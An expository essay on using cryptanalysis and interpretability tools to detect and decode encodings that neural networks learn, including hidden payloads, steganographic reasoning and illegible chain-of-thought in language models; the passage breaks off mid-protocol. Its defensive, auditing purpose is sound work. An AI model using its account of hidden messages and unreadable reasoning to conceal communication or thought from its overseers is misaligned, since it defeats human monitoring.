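# Cryptanalysis as a way to read the encodings that neural networks learn

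## Learned encodings, attack models and interpretability tools

Cryptanalysis is the study of how to read encoded messages without the key, and of how to work out the scheme that encoded them. For most of its history, people devised these schemes, but neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind modern AI, sometimes learn their own. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until its outputs score well on some task. Occasionally those outputs carry information in a form that no person can read. Nobody wrote these schemes down, so the question is whether cryptanalysis can recover them.

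A *learned encoding* is a mapping from information to signals that a network acquired in training and that no person specified step by step. Taken literally, this definition covers every layer of every network, since each layer turns its input into new numbers. A codebreaker is interested only in signals that one network sends to another, or that a network writes out and later reads back.

### Four kinds of learned encoding

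Some learned encodings are ciphers trained for secrecy. Researchers give two networks a shared key and reward them when they can decode each other's messages but a third network that intercepts the messages cannot. Other encodings are by-products of training for another task. For example, a network that learns to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back can reconstruct the photographs more accurately if it stores their fine detail in faint variations of the maps, even though training doesn't reward it for hiding anything.

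Language models, the networks that write text, can produce two more kinds of encoding. The first is a *payload*, a message hidden in an ordinary-looking answer, for instance through the model's choice among several suitable words. The second is reasoning that is visible but unreadable. Many current models write out their steps before they answer, in what researchers call the chain of thought. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) trained one such model to write its steps in ROT-13, a cipher that moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet.

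ROT-13 is a borderline case of a learned encoding, because Fang and Marks chose the cipher and the network only had to learn its own way of reasoning in it. They wanted a controlled test, and they warn that a code that arose through reinforcement learning (training by reward) could be more complex and might not map so neatly onto English.

An analyst looking for a hidden payload first has to establish that there is a message. Illegible reasoning doesn't require this step because, as with a page of ROT-13, anyone can see that there is something to decode. Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) sets apart "concealment systems", such as invisible ink or a message inside an innocent text, which hide the existence of a message from the enemy. The usual word for this is *steganography*.

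A language model could in principle combine the two. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, distinguish hiding a value the model already has from steganographic reasoning, in which the text appears to reason about one topic while the model uses it to reason about another. When they wrote, nobody had observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. In their experiments, models learned to hide given values, or to reason in an illegible format, far more readily than they learned steganographic reasoning. The exception was a repetitive packing puzzle whose answers leave many arbitrary choices open. An analyst should therefore probably expect to find hidden messages and unreadable reasoning before steganographic reasoning, though the puzzle result is a reason not to rule out the last.

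### Keys, the one-time pad and Kerckhoffs's principle

In cryptography, the *plaintext* is the message, the *ciphertext* is its encoded form, and the *key* is the secret value that selects the encoding. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, describe a cipher as a family of reversible transformations, one for each key. They write C = S_K(P), which means that the system S uses the key K to turn the plaintext P into the ciphertext C. A receiver who knows K can reverse the transformation. ROT-13 belongs to the family of alphabet shifts, and its key is 13. Only 25 shifts change the text, so an analyst who suspects a shift can try them all.

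The *one-time pad* is a cipher that resists every attack of this sort. It adds to each message a fresh random key of equal length. With bits, the addition is exclusive-or (written ⊕), which gives 0 when two bits agree and 1 when they differ, so the message 1011 and the key 0110 give the ciphertext 1101. An eavesdropper who sees 1101 learns nothing about the message's content, because each of the sixteen possible four-bit messages gives 1101 under exactly one key, and all sixteen keys were equally likely. Shannon defined this property, perfect secrecy, as H(P | C) = H(P), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The equation means that the uncertainty about the message P is the same after seeing the ciphertext C as it was before.

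The guarantee fails if the sender uses a key twice. Adding the two ciphertexts cancels the key and leaves the sum of the two plaintexts, C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂, and an analyst can often recover both plaintexts from this sum by guessing likely words. The pad also needs a key as long as the message, which Diffie and Hellman consider impractical for most uses. Ordinary ciphers provide computational security instead, meaning that the ciphertext contains enough information to determine the message, but extracting it would take too much computation. In the extreme case where a network had learned a true one-time pad and the analyst could not get the keys, no analysis of the ciphertext could recover the message.

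The other classical idea concerns what an analyst may assume. In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. The second was that the enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble. Shannon's version was "the enemy knows the system." In the modern form given by Petitcolas (2023) in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, the security of a system must depend only on the choice of its keys, and everything else should count as public knowledge.

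A conventional codebreaker knows the algorithm and looks for the key, but an analyst studying a learned encoding usually has no description of the algorithm, and there may be no key. The same information may always produce the same signal, in which case the encoding is secret only because nobody has yet worked out the rule. Such a system is weak by Kerckhoffs's standard, because anyone who works out the rule can read every message, past and future.

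### The ladder of access

Diffie and Hellman sort attacks into three levels by what is available to the analyst. These levels also apply to neural networks, where a fourth is possible.

| Access | What the analyst has | An example with a neural network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ciphertext-only | Encoded messages alone | A log of unreadable reasoning |
| Known-plaintext | Encoded messages together with what they mean | Maps from an image translator, with the photographs that went in |
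| Chosen-plaintext | Encodings of any messages the analyst picks | An encoding network that accepts any input and returns its output |
| White-box | The network's weights, and its internal activity while it runs | A downloaded model on the auditor's own machines |

An analyst who has only ciphertext relies on the statistics of the plaintext. For example, the letter e makes up about 13 percent of English text, and correspondence probably begins with "Dear Sir". Diffie and Hellman consider a cipher totally insecure if this kind of attack can break it.

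An analyst can need surprisingly little ciphertext to single out a key in principle. A rough estimate of the amount, called the *unicity distance*, is the entropy of the key divided by the redundancy of the plaintext. English has a redundancy of about 0.8, so a cipher with a 56-bit key has a unicity distance of 56/0.8 = 70 bits, or fewer than nine 8-bit characters. The formula doesn't measure how long the search would take, and it applies only if the analyst knows the cipher and the language. The plaintext behind a learned encoding may be English, but it may also be a photograph or a few bits of some internal count, and then the analyst has to guess its statistics too.

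An attacker can get known plaintext when a government publishes a message that it once sent in cipher. Chosen plaintext is harder to get, but Diffie and Hellman give examples. A company can submit a proposal to a competitor, which may then encipher it and send it to headquarters. Enemy codebreakers can send radar challenges to a military aircraft and collect the encrypted replies. The methods an attacker can use depend on this access. Differential analysis normally requires chosen plaintext, because the attacker changes an input in a controlled way and studies how the output changes. Linear analysis can be done with known plaintext, which the attacker uses to look for sums of input, output and key bits whose probability of being 0 differs from one half.

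Diffie and Hellman also call cryptanalysis "a system identification problem", the engineer's term for working out an unknown system from its inputs and outputs. A known-plaintext attack corresponds to the passive version of the problem and a chosen-plaintext attack to the active one. They add that cryptography differs from other fields in that its designers want the system to be hard to identify. Learned encodings should be easier to identify than ciphers, because a code that arose as a by-product was never under pressure to resist analysis. Training against an eavesdropping network does create such pressure, but only from that eavesdropper, which may have been a poor codebreaker.

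An auditor who holds the weights has more access than an attacker at any of the three classical levels. The auditor can run the network on any input, record every internal value, change one of them and let the rest of the computation continue. If the network takes messages as input, this access includes everything the classical levels offer and requires only computing time.

An auditor who has read every weight may still lack the key. If a fresh key arrives from outside with each message, the weights do not contain it, and a well-made cipher stays secure against that auditor. The auditor can overcome this only by observing the sender while it processes both the key and the message.

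With language models, the plaintext is more often the problem. The auditor chooses the prompt but not the reasoning that follows, so they have chosen-plaintext access only in a loose sense, and they have no list of true meanings to check a decoding against. Fang and Marks had such a list because they chose the cipher themselves.

Many auditors do not have access to a model's weights. Fang and Marks wanted to study a model's internal activity while it reasoned in ROT-13, but none of the open-weight models they tried could do this coherently from instructions alone. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku could, but its weights are not public, so they retrained an open model instead.

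### Three kinds of success

"Breaking" a learned encoding can mean detecting that it exists, recovering messages, or recovering the rule.

Detection means showing that a signal carries encoded information. The formal tool is a *distinguisher*, a test that separates encoded output from random data, or from ordinary text or images in the case of steganography, better than chance. Detection can be hard. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 used harmless-looking words such as "marinade" in its reasoning for unclear reasons. Fang and Marks cite this as a sign of opaque reasoning in a leading model. An odd word may stand for something or may be a meaningless habit, and inspecting the word alone will not show which.

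Recovering messages means turning signals back into what they stand for. To recover the rule, an analyst must explain how the encoding works in terms a person can check, and precisely enough to predict the signal for a message nobody has encoded. If the encoding is fixed and has no key, anyone who knows the rule can also recover the messages.

In other cases, an analyst can break an encoding without understanding how it works. Suppose the analyst collects many pairs of messages and encodings and trains a second network to decode. If that network correctly decodes every new message, cryptographers would count it as a serious break. They use the term *global deduction* for finding an algorithm equivalent to a cipher's encryption or decryption without learning the key. But the analyst now has two networks that nobody understands, and cannot predict when the decoder will fail. Understanding an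 encoding may also not be enough to break it. An analyst might study a network that implements a one-time pad, find that it computes exclusive-or, and write down the complete rule, yet still be unable to read a single intercepted message without its key.

A recovered message can still be obscure. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* describes Edgar Allan Poe's story "The Gold-Bug", in which the directions to a treasure are written in invisible ink and in a substitution cipher, and the deciphered text is a riddle. Similarly, an auditor who translates a model's private shorthand into English words may still have to work out what the message means.

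### Looking inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network into algorithms that people can understand. Researchers start with white-box access and analyze the network's *activations*, the values its internal units take while it processes a particular input. Unlike weights, which stay fixed after training, activations vary with the input.

Researchers usually begin by looking for features, which are directions in activation space that correspond to a concept, and then study how those features affect the output. *Interpreting Emergent Features in Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis* (2025) describes this order of work in a study of networks that attack ciphers. Single units are often a poor guide to a network's features. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has units by storing them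 as overlapping combinations of units. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) lists superposition among the field's main difficulties.

A *linear probe* is a linear model trained to predict specific information from the activations of one layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares probes to thermometers because they take a reading and leave the network unchanged. Naseem points out that a probe's high accuracy shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. A successful probe for a hidden message is therefore good evidence that the message is present, but much weaker evidence about the encoding rule.

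The *logit lens* turns a language model's intermediate activity into words by applying the model's final output layer to it. It is the main tool Fang and Marks used to read the ROT-13 reasoning. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT Neo, and that even where it seems to work, features may take a different form in different layers. The method also requires a vocabulary, so it can't be used on a network that outputs pictures or bits.

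Unlike the other two tools, which only observe the network, *activation patching* intervenes in it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define it as overwriting some activations during one run with stored activations from a run on a different input, and watching how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activation at one layer and one word position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If the answer stays at "Rome", the relevant information is elsewhere. The idea is close to a chosen-plaintext attack that the analyst carries out halfway through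 the cipher.

A *circuit* is a set of the network's units and connections that carries out a particular function. Finding the circuit behind an encoding would come closest to recovering the rule, because it would show step by step how the network turns a message into a signal. Researchers find circuits largely by patching one component after another. Naseem calls patching the gold standard for establishing cause, but the number of combinations to test grows very quickly. Automated searches reduce this work but may miss a circuit spread over many components.

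## How differential, linear and known-plaintext analysis work

Differential, linear and known-plaintext analysis need only inputs and outputs, unlike patching and circuit-finding, which require access to a network's internal values. A small table from a real cipher is enough to show how all three kinds of analysis work.

Bogdanov, Knudsen and colleagues, in *PRESENT*, described a cipher for devices with very little computing power, such as RFID tags. PRESENT encrypts 64 bits at a time in 31 rounds. Each round adds key bits to the data by exclusive-or, replaces every group of four bits according to a fixed table, and moves the 64 bits to new positions. Cryptographers call the table an S-box, for "substitution box". Here is PRESENT's in hexadecimal, where A to F stand for 10 to 15, with the binary form in brackets:

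| Input | Output | Input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (0000) | C (1100) | 8 (1000) | 3 (0011) |
| 1 (0001) | 5 (0101) | 9 (1001) | E (1110) |
| 2 (0010) | 6 (0110) | A (1010) | F (1111) |
| 3 (0011) | B (1011) | B (1011) | 8 (1000) |
| 4 (0100) | 9 (1001) | C (1100) | 4 (0100) |
| 5 (0101) | 0 (0000) | D (1101) | 7 (0111) |
| 6 (0110) | A (1010) | E (1110) | 1 (0001) |
| 7 (0111) | D (1101) | F (1111) | 2 (0010) |

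Bit 0 is the rightmost bit and bit 3 the leftmost. The S-box is the only part of a round that is not linear over bits. In the other two steps, every output bit is an exclusive-or of input bits and key bits, so a cipher built from those steps alone would reduce to a set of simultaneous linear equations.

### Differential analysis

In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir (1991) proposed encrypting messages in pairs and studying how the difference between the two changes through the cipher. The difference is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the pair, so 0 and 1 differ by 1, and so do 6 and 7. Taking the difference cancels the key. If a round XORs k into both messages, their difference is (x ⊕ k) ⊕ (x′ ⊕ k) = x ⊕ x′, because k ⊕ k = 0. Moving bits to new positions moves the difference in the same way, so only the S-box makes the outcome uncertain.

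Eight pairs of inputs differ by 1:

| Inputs | Outputs | Output difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1 | C, 5 | 9 |
| 2, 3 | 6, B | D |
| 4, 5 | 9, 0 | 9 |
| 6, 7 | A, D | 7 |
| 8, 9 | 3, E | D |
| A, B | F, 8 | 7 |
| C, D | 4, 7 | 3 |
| E, F | 1, 2 | 3 |

Only the output differences 3, 7, 9 and D occur, each for two pairs, or 4 of the 16 inputs. The *difference distribution table* has a row for every input difference and a column for every output difference, and each entry is the number of inputs that produce that combination. Row 1 has a 4 in columns 3, 7, 9 and D and zeros elsewhere.

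PRESENT's designers chose an S-box with no entry above 4, apart from the trivial case in which identical inputs give identical outputs. They also required that changing one input bit always change at least two output bits, as it does in every pair above. Heys's *A Tutorial on Linear and Differential Cryptanalysis* uses an S-box from an older cipher that has an entry of 8, so one input difference produces the same output difference half the time.

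An analyst can use such a table to recover the key of a toy cipher. The cipher XORs a secret k with its 4-bit input, applies the PRESENT S-box, and XORs a second secret with the output. The analyst submits 0, 1 and 4 and receives 7, 4 and 9. The first two inputs differ by 1 and their outputs by 3, which happens only if the S-box received C and D or E and F. The S-box receives k itself when the input is 0, so k must be C, D, E or F. The inputs 0 and 4 differ by 4 and their outputs by E, which happens only if the S-box received A and E, so k must be A or E. Only E fits both observations. The S-box turns E into 1 and the cipher returned 7, so the second secret is 1 ⊕ 7 = 6.

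A real cipher has many rounds, and the analyst sees only the first input and the last output. The analyst therefore chains differences, using the likely output difference of one round as the input difference of the next. In PRESENT, suppose the two rightmost of the sixteen S-boxes each receive the difference 1. Each turns it into 3 with probability 1/4. The permutation then rearranges the four changed bits so that two S-boxes in the next round each receive the difference 3. Each of these turns 3 into 1 with probability 1/8, and the permutation returns the changed bits to the two rightmost S-boxes. The differences follow this path through both rounds with probability (1/4)² × (1/8)² = 2⁻¹⁰, and the pattern can then repeat.

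Biham and Shamir call such a sequence a *characteristic*. A characteristic that can be joined to itself is especially useful, because each extra round lowers the probability by a fixed average factor. Bogdanov and colleagues give this characteristic a probability of 2⁻²⁵ over five rounds. They tested the two-round version on 100 independent sets of round keys, using 2²³ chosen pairs, and observed the predicted frequency.

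To recover key bits, the analyst uses a characteristic that covers all but the last round. They guess part of the last round's key, undo that round for every pair of ciphertexts, and count how often the predicted difference appears. Heys ran this attack on a four-round toy cipher with a characteristic of probability 27/1024, or 2.64 percent. Over 5,000 pairs, the correct guess for eight key bits produced the difference 2.44 percent of the time, and the highest rate for a wrong guess in the printed results was 1.36 percent.

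The number of pairs an attack needs is its *data complexity*. For differential analysis it is roughly c/p, where p is the probability of the characteristic and c is a small constant, because the analyst needs a few pairs that follow the predicted path. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that every five-round characteristic of the cipher PRESENT involves at least ten S-boxes with a non-zero difference. A 25-round characteristic therefore involves at least fifty, each with a probability of at most 1/4, so its overall probability is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. An attack using it would need at least about 2¹⁰⁰ pairs, far more than the 2⁶⁴ possible 64-bit messages can supply. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of PRESENT*, Wang (2007) attacked 16 of the cipher's 31 rounds.

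The method did better against the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the 16-round US civilian cipher of the 1970s. Biham and Shamir first broke a six-round version in under 0.3 seconds on a personal computer with 240 ciphertexts. Their attack on the full cipher, described in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, needs 2⁴⁷ chosen plaintexts, about 140 trillion.

### Linear analysis

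Few targets will encrypt 140 trillion messages chosen by an attacker. *Linear Cryptanalysis Method for DES Cipher* (Matsui, 1994) introduced an attack that works with messages the analyst knows but did not choose. The attack approximates the cipher with a linear expression that is sometimes wrong.

In the PRESENT S-box, the exclusive-or of input bits 0, 2 and 3 equals output bit 0 for 12 of the 16 inputs. Take the input 5, which is 0101. Its bits 0, 2 and 3 are 1, 1 and 0, which sum to 0, and the output is 0000, so the relation holds. A formula in zkSecurity's *S-Boxes*, a chapter of an online course, explains the exceptions. With x for input bits and y for output bits, it is

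y₀ = x₀ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ x₁x₂

The product x₁x₂ is 1 only if both bits are 1, which happens for the inputs 6, 7, E and F. Ignoring the product gives a linear rule that is wrong on exactly those four.

Cryptographers write the choice of bits as a *mask*. The input mask here is 1101, or D in hexadecimal, and the output mask is 0001, or 1. The *bias* of a relation is the probability that it holds minus one half, which here is 12/16 − 1/2 = 1/4. The *linear approximation table* has a row for each input mask and a column for each output mask. Each entry is the number of inputs for which the two masked sums agree, minus 8. The entry in row D, column 1 is +4, and dividing it by 16 gives the bias. Computing the table is also a form of Fourier analysis. A negative entry is just as useful as a positive one of the same size, because when a relation usually fails, its opposite usually holds. PRESENT's designers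 allowed no entry above 4 or below −4, so this relation is as strong as any in the table.

The key enters as a constant. If the cipher adds k to the input before the S-box, then

x₀ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ y₀ = k₀ ⊕ k₂ ⊕ k₃

holds with probability 3/4. The analyst can compute the left side for every known pair. The value that turns up more often is probably the right side, which gives one bit of information about the key.

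A weaker bias takes more pairs to detect. Over N pairs, the observed frequency has a standard deviation of about 1/(2√N), so a bias of ε is two standard deviations from one half when N = 1/ε². Matsui calculates a success rate of 97.7 percent with that many pairs, 84.1 percent with a quarter as many and 99.8 percent with twice as many. The data complexity of linear analysis is therefore of order 1/ε², so halving the bias quadruples the number of pairs needed.

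Chaining works by addition. If one relation ends in some intermediate bits and the next begins with the same bits, their exclusive-or cancels them, and what remains involves only plaintext, ciphertext and key. Matsui's *piling-up lemma* gives the bias of the result. For n independent relations with biases ε₁ to εₙ,

ε = 2ⁿ⁻¹ × ε₁ × ε₂ × … × εₙ

For example, two independent relations with a bias of 1/4 each hold with probability 3/4. Their sum is correct if both hold, with probability 9/16, or if both fail, with probability 1/16. The total is 10/16, a bias of 1/8, which matches the formula (2 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/8). Each further relation of the same strength halves the bias.

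In DES, the best approximation of a single round holds with probability 12/64. Matsui uses it in the first and third of three rounds to get an expression that holds 70 percent of the time. For five rounds, the best expression holds 51.9 percent of the time, and an analyst needs about 2,800 known plaintexts to exploit it. Breaking eight rounds took 2²¹ known plaintexts and 40 seconds on a workstation of the time. Breaking the full 16 rounds takes 2⁴⁷ known plaintexts, as many as the differential attack needs, but the analyst doesn't have to choose them.

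Bogdanov and colleagues proved that no approximation of four rounds of PRESENT has a bias above 2⁻⁷. Seven four-round blocks cover 28 rounds, and the lemma limits their combined bias to 2⁶ × (2⁻⁷)⁷ = 2⁻⁴³. The rule 1/ε² then gives 2⁸⁶ known plaintexts. Bogdanov and colleagues give 2⁸⁴, which matches the quarter-sized sample in Matsui's calculation. Both numbers far exceed the 2⁶⁴ plaintexts that exist.

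The lemma assumes independence, which holds only approximately in ciphers. Neighbouring S-boxes in DES share input bits, and Bloecher and Dichtl found severe errors in the probabilities predicted for attacks that combine them. Heys adds that several chains can start and end at the same bits and reinforce one another, so showing that each chain is weak doesn't prove a cipher safe. In practice, the estimate is usually close. On the toy cipher, Heys predicted a bias of 0.031 and measured 0.034 over 10,000 pairs.

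Linear analysis can sometimes work without any plaintext. If the messages are not random, the plaintext part of an expression is itself biased, and the analyst can drop it, though the remaining relation is weaker. Matsui considered English text stored in ASCII, where one sum of three plaintext bits equals 0 at most 35 percent of the time. This bias is enough to break eight-round DES with about 2²⁹ ciphertexts alone. This is encouraging for learned encodings, since an analyst may have a good idea of what a network's messages are usually about but no record of any particular message.

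### Solving a linear cipher from known pairs

If an encoding is exactly linear over bits, statistics are unnecessary. Suppose an encoder turns four message bits into one signal bit by taking the exclusive-or of some of them, and the analyst wants to know which. Write a₁ to a₄ for the unknowns, numbering the message bits from left to right, where aᵢ = 1 means that the encoder uses bit i. Every known pair gives one equation:

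| Message | Signal | Equation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1100 | 1 | a₁ ⊕ a₂ = 1 |
| 0110 | 1 | a₂ ⊕ a₃ = 1 |
| 0111 | 0 | a₂ ⊕ a₃ ⊕ a₄ = 0 |
| 1110 | 0 | a₁ ⊕ a₂ ⊕ a₃ = 0 |

Gaussian elimination, the usual method for solving simultaneous equations, adds equations together to isolate each unknown. Adding the first and fourth equations gives a₃ = 1. The second then gives a₂ = 0, and the first gives a₁ = 1. Adding the second and third gives a₄ = 1. The signal is therefore the exclusive-or of the first, third and fourth message bits, so the analyst can predict it for the other twelve messages.

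In general, n unknown bits need n independent equations. A fifth pair such as 1010 → 0 would add nothing, because 1010 is the sum of the first two messages, so its signal must be the sum of their signals. If the messages are random, an analyst should collect a few extra pairs. With n + 10 pairs, the chance that the equations still fall short is less than one in a thousand. If the signal has many bits, each message gives one equation per signal bit, so the same messages work for all of them. If the encoder also adds a fixed key to the signal, each signal bit has one more unknown, and the analyst needs n + 1 messages.

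Solving m equations in d unknowns takes on the order of md² steps, the figure that *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) uses for elimination over bits. For 256 equations in 256 unknowns, that is about 17 million steps, whereas trying every possible rule would take 2²⁵⁶.

This attack fails against PRESENT because the cipher's S-box includes products like x₁x₂. Bogdanov and colleagues describe the complete cipher as 11,067 quadratic equations in 4,216 variables. Elimination alone cannot solve such a system, and no efficient method is known for solving quadratic systems in general.

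The analyst can also use spare pairs to test whether a learned encoding is linear. After solving for the n unknowns, the analyst checks whether the solution correctly predicts, say, twenty further signal bits. An unrelated rule would get all twenty right about once in a million tries.

### Trained networks in place of ciphers

The layers of a network are a little like the rounds of a cipher. But every layer usually has its own weights and mixes hundreds or thousands of real numbers at once, so there is no 4-bit table to write out and no characteristic that repeats from layer to layer.

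Chaining probably matters less for networks than for ciphers. Codebreakers chain rounds because the end-to-end statistics of a good cipher are too faint to find by trial. A learned encoder that never had to resist analysis may show strong end-to-end patterns, and the analyst can then treat the whole network as one large S-box and measure it directly. If the patterns are faint, an auditor with the weights can go layer by layer, but should be wary of multiplying the results. In a cipher, new key bits enter at every round and help keep the rounds roughly independent. A network has no such source of randomness between layers, and units in one layer typically share most of their inputs. Neighbouring DES S-boxes overlap less than this, and their overlap was still enough to make the piling-up lemma unreliable.

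### Differences between numbers and between tokens

Differential analysis is the easiest of the three methods to apply to neural encoders. Heys notes that a difference can be an ordinary subtraction instead of an exclusive-or, which suits an encoder that outputs real numbers. Differences between real-valued outputs almost never repeat exactly, so the analyst has to sort them into ranges or record their average and spread. The analyst also has to choose the size of the input change. A very small change measures the encoder's slope at one message, while a large one may show quite different behaviour.

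If a given change to the input produces the same change in the output for every starting message, the encoder is linear with respect to that change. The equivalent in a difference distribution table is a row whose only nonzero entry is 16. An analyst who finds this for every change they try can go straight to solving equations.

Differential cryptanalysis makes two assumptions that may fail for neural networks. The first is that the key cancels out when the analyst takes the difference within a pair, as it does when a cipher adds the key. A network that receives a key as an extra input can combine it with the message in any way it has learned, so the analyst has to keep the key fixed within each pair and repeat the experiment with many keys to see which patterns persist. The second assumption is that harmless output looks random. For a cipher with n-bit blocks, any output difference more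 frequent than 1 in 2ⁿ is suspicious. Most networks give similar outputs for similar inputs even without a hidden message, so the analyst needs a different baseline, ideally a network that does the same task and carries no hidden message. A neural distinguisher, which is a network trained to recognise telltale differences, needs an equally careful choice of baseline.

Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has an identification number, but these numbers are arbitrary, so subtracting one from another is meaningless. It is better to change one element of the meaning, such as the colour of an object, and tabulate which tokens appear or disappear. An inserted token shifts every token after it, so the analyst has to align the two outputs before comparing them.

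Many models also choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can give two different answers. A zero input difference then no longer guarantees a zero output difference, and the analyst must measure how much the output varies when the input stays the same. Even slight noise can make a test that requires an exact match fail often. If an encoder flips each of 64 output bits 1 percent of the time, an output difference that should appear in every pair appears intact in only about 28 percent of them. Testing a few bits at a time avoids most of this loss.

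### Searching for biased relations

Linear analysis tolerates noise better. If an encoder flips an output bit with probability η, the flip acts as one more relation in the chain, and by the piling-up lemma the bias shrinks from ε to ε(1 − 2η). Noise of 1 percent barely changes the bias, but 25 percent halves it, so the analyst needs four times as many pairs.

The method still needs bits, and a trained encoder may not output any. An analyst can create them with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a pixel is brighter than average or whether token 12 occurs in the message. Reducing a real-valued output to a bit loses information, so an analyst can use an ordinary correlation coefficient instead. For tokens, the usual measure is *mutual information*, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. The PRESENT relation that holds for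 12 of 16 inputs has a mutual information of about 0.19 bits out of a possible 1.

Testing one feature at a time can miss rules that combine features. If a token's presence depends on the exclusive-or of two features of the message, and each feature is present half the time independently of the other, neither feature alone is correlated with the token. Linear analysis finds such rules because it tests sums, but the number of sums grows quickly. The 4-bit S-box has 256 combinations of input and output masks. A 20-bit message with a 20-bit signal has about a trillion, and some of these will look biased by chance. Distinguishing a real bias of ε from the largest chance bias takes about 14/ε² pairs. An analyst with less data has to narrow the search in advance, based on what the network is likely to encode.

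Matsui's calculations also assume random plaintexts, but the messages that a trained network encodes are rarely random. If most of the circles in a collection of images are red, a token that means "circle" will seem to mean "red" as well. An analyst who can choose the messages can prevent this by pairing every colour equally often with every shape. An analyst who has only a log can compare cases that share a shape, provided the log contains enough red squares.

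### Decoding from pairs when the units are unknown

If the encoder is linear, solving for the rule is even simpler with real numbers than with bits. Each output is a weighted sum of n inputs plus a constant, and n + 1 independent input-output pairs determine the weights and the constant. If the outputs contain random noise, the analyst collects more pairs and chooses the weights and constant that give the smallest total squared error. The noise averages out as the number of pairs grows.

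Errors accumulate instead when the equations are over bits. Elimination works by adding equations, and a sum is wrong whenever an odd number of its parts are wrong. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman calculate how likely a sum is to be correct in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*. If a quarter of the signal bits are wrong, the sum of s of them is correct with probability 1/2 + (1/2)ˢ⁺¹. For ten equations that is 50.05 percent, so an analyst would need about four million such sums to read one bit with confidence.

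Blum and colleagues found a way to add fewer equations. They collect far more pairs than elimination needs and look for messages that agree on a block of bits, so that one addition clears the whole block. The running time is 2^O(n/log n), only slightly better than trying all 2ⁿ rules. Researchers still treat the problem as hard. A proof in *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026), for example, assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm solves it.

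Small errors on real numbers are harmless only as long as the numbers don't wrap around. *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026) discusses a related problem, learning with errors, alongside the noisy-bit version. Its errors are small, but the arithmetic is modulo a number q, so a sum that reaches q starts again from zero. Cryptographers base ciphers on the difficulty of this problem. A network seems unlikely to arrive at such a scheme by accident, and the difficulty disappears anyway if a learned rule involves only twenty bits. There are then about a million candidate rules to test, and with a few hundred pairs the right one would agree with about 75 percent of the signals while the others stayed near 50 percent.

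All of these calculations require the analyst to know what the variables are. In a code made of tokens, the analyst may not know where one unit ends and the next begins. In *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, Boldt and Mortensen (2025) addressed this problem for codes that networks invent when training rewards them for describing things to each other. Their algorithm, CSAR, takes messages paired with their meanings. It counts how often each run of tokens occurs with each combination of meanings, selects the pair with the highest mutual information, deletes that pair from the data, and repeats on what is left.

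In one game, the algorithm concluded that token 32 meant "circle" and that 3 followed by 6 meant "not gray". The average unit was between 1.5 and 3.1 tokens long, depending on the game, so treating each token as a word would have been a mistake. In all five codes that Boldt and Mortensen studied, it was more common for one meaning to have several forms than for one form to have several meanings. They point out that training penalises ambiguity but not inefficiency. The same pattern appears in homophonic ciphers, which give common letters several symbols to disguise their frequency.

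Nobody knows the true units of an invented code, so Boldt and Mortensen tested CSAR on artificial languages they had built. It recovered the units far better than standard alignment methods from machine translation. Most of its mistakes added or missed a single token or element of meaning. Accuracy fell most when data was scarce, when units of several tokens overlapped, and when the meaning of a message was not the sum of the meanings of its parts. CSAR also cannot revise a choice, so an early mistake can distort later choices.

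CSAR still depends on someone to divide the meanings into elements first. If the analyst lists colours and shapes but the network encodes brightness, the algorithm will still return a dictionary of colours and shapes. Some entries may even predict well, because yellow things tend to be bright. New messages in which brightness varies but colour stays the same would expose the mistake, but the analyst needs chosen plaintext to get them.

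## The neural key exchange of 2002 and its three breaks

Two people who want to use a cipher must first agree on a key, and they may have only a public channel for doing so. In *Secure exchange of information by synchronization of neural networks*, Kanter, Kinzel and Kanter (2001) proposed using two neural networks that train on each other's outputs until their weights match. The matching weights serve as the key. The proposal appeared in a physics journal in 2002, and three cryptographers broke it in three different ways before the end of that year.

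The scheme is a key agreement protocol, not a cipher, because it carries no message. Two parties start with different secrets and end with the same one, which neither of them chose. They still need a cipher to encrypt anything, and *Neural Cryptography* (2002) suggests DES or its successor AES. The scheme is a borderline case of a learned encoding because people specified the networks and the training rule completely, and training produces only the final weights.

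### How the networks arrive at a key

Each party runs a *tree parity machine*, a small network of K perceptrons. Each perceptron multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight, adds up the products and outputs the sign of the sum, +1 or −1. The inputs are also +1 or −1, and the weights are whole numbers from −L to L. The machine's output is the product of the K signs, a single bit. The cryptographers attacked machines with K = 3, N = 101 and L = 3, which give each party 303 weights with seven possible values each, or about 850 bits of secret information.

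The protocol runs as follows:

1. Each party, A and B, picks random weights and keeps them secret.
2. The parties generate new random inputs in public.
3. Each party feeds these inputs to its own machine and announces the output bit.
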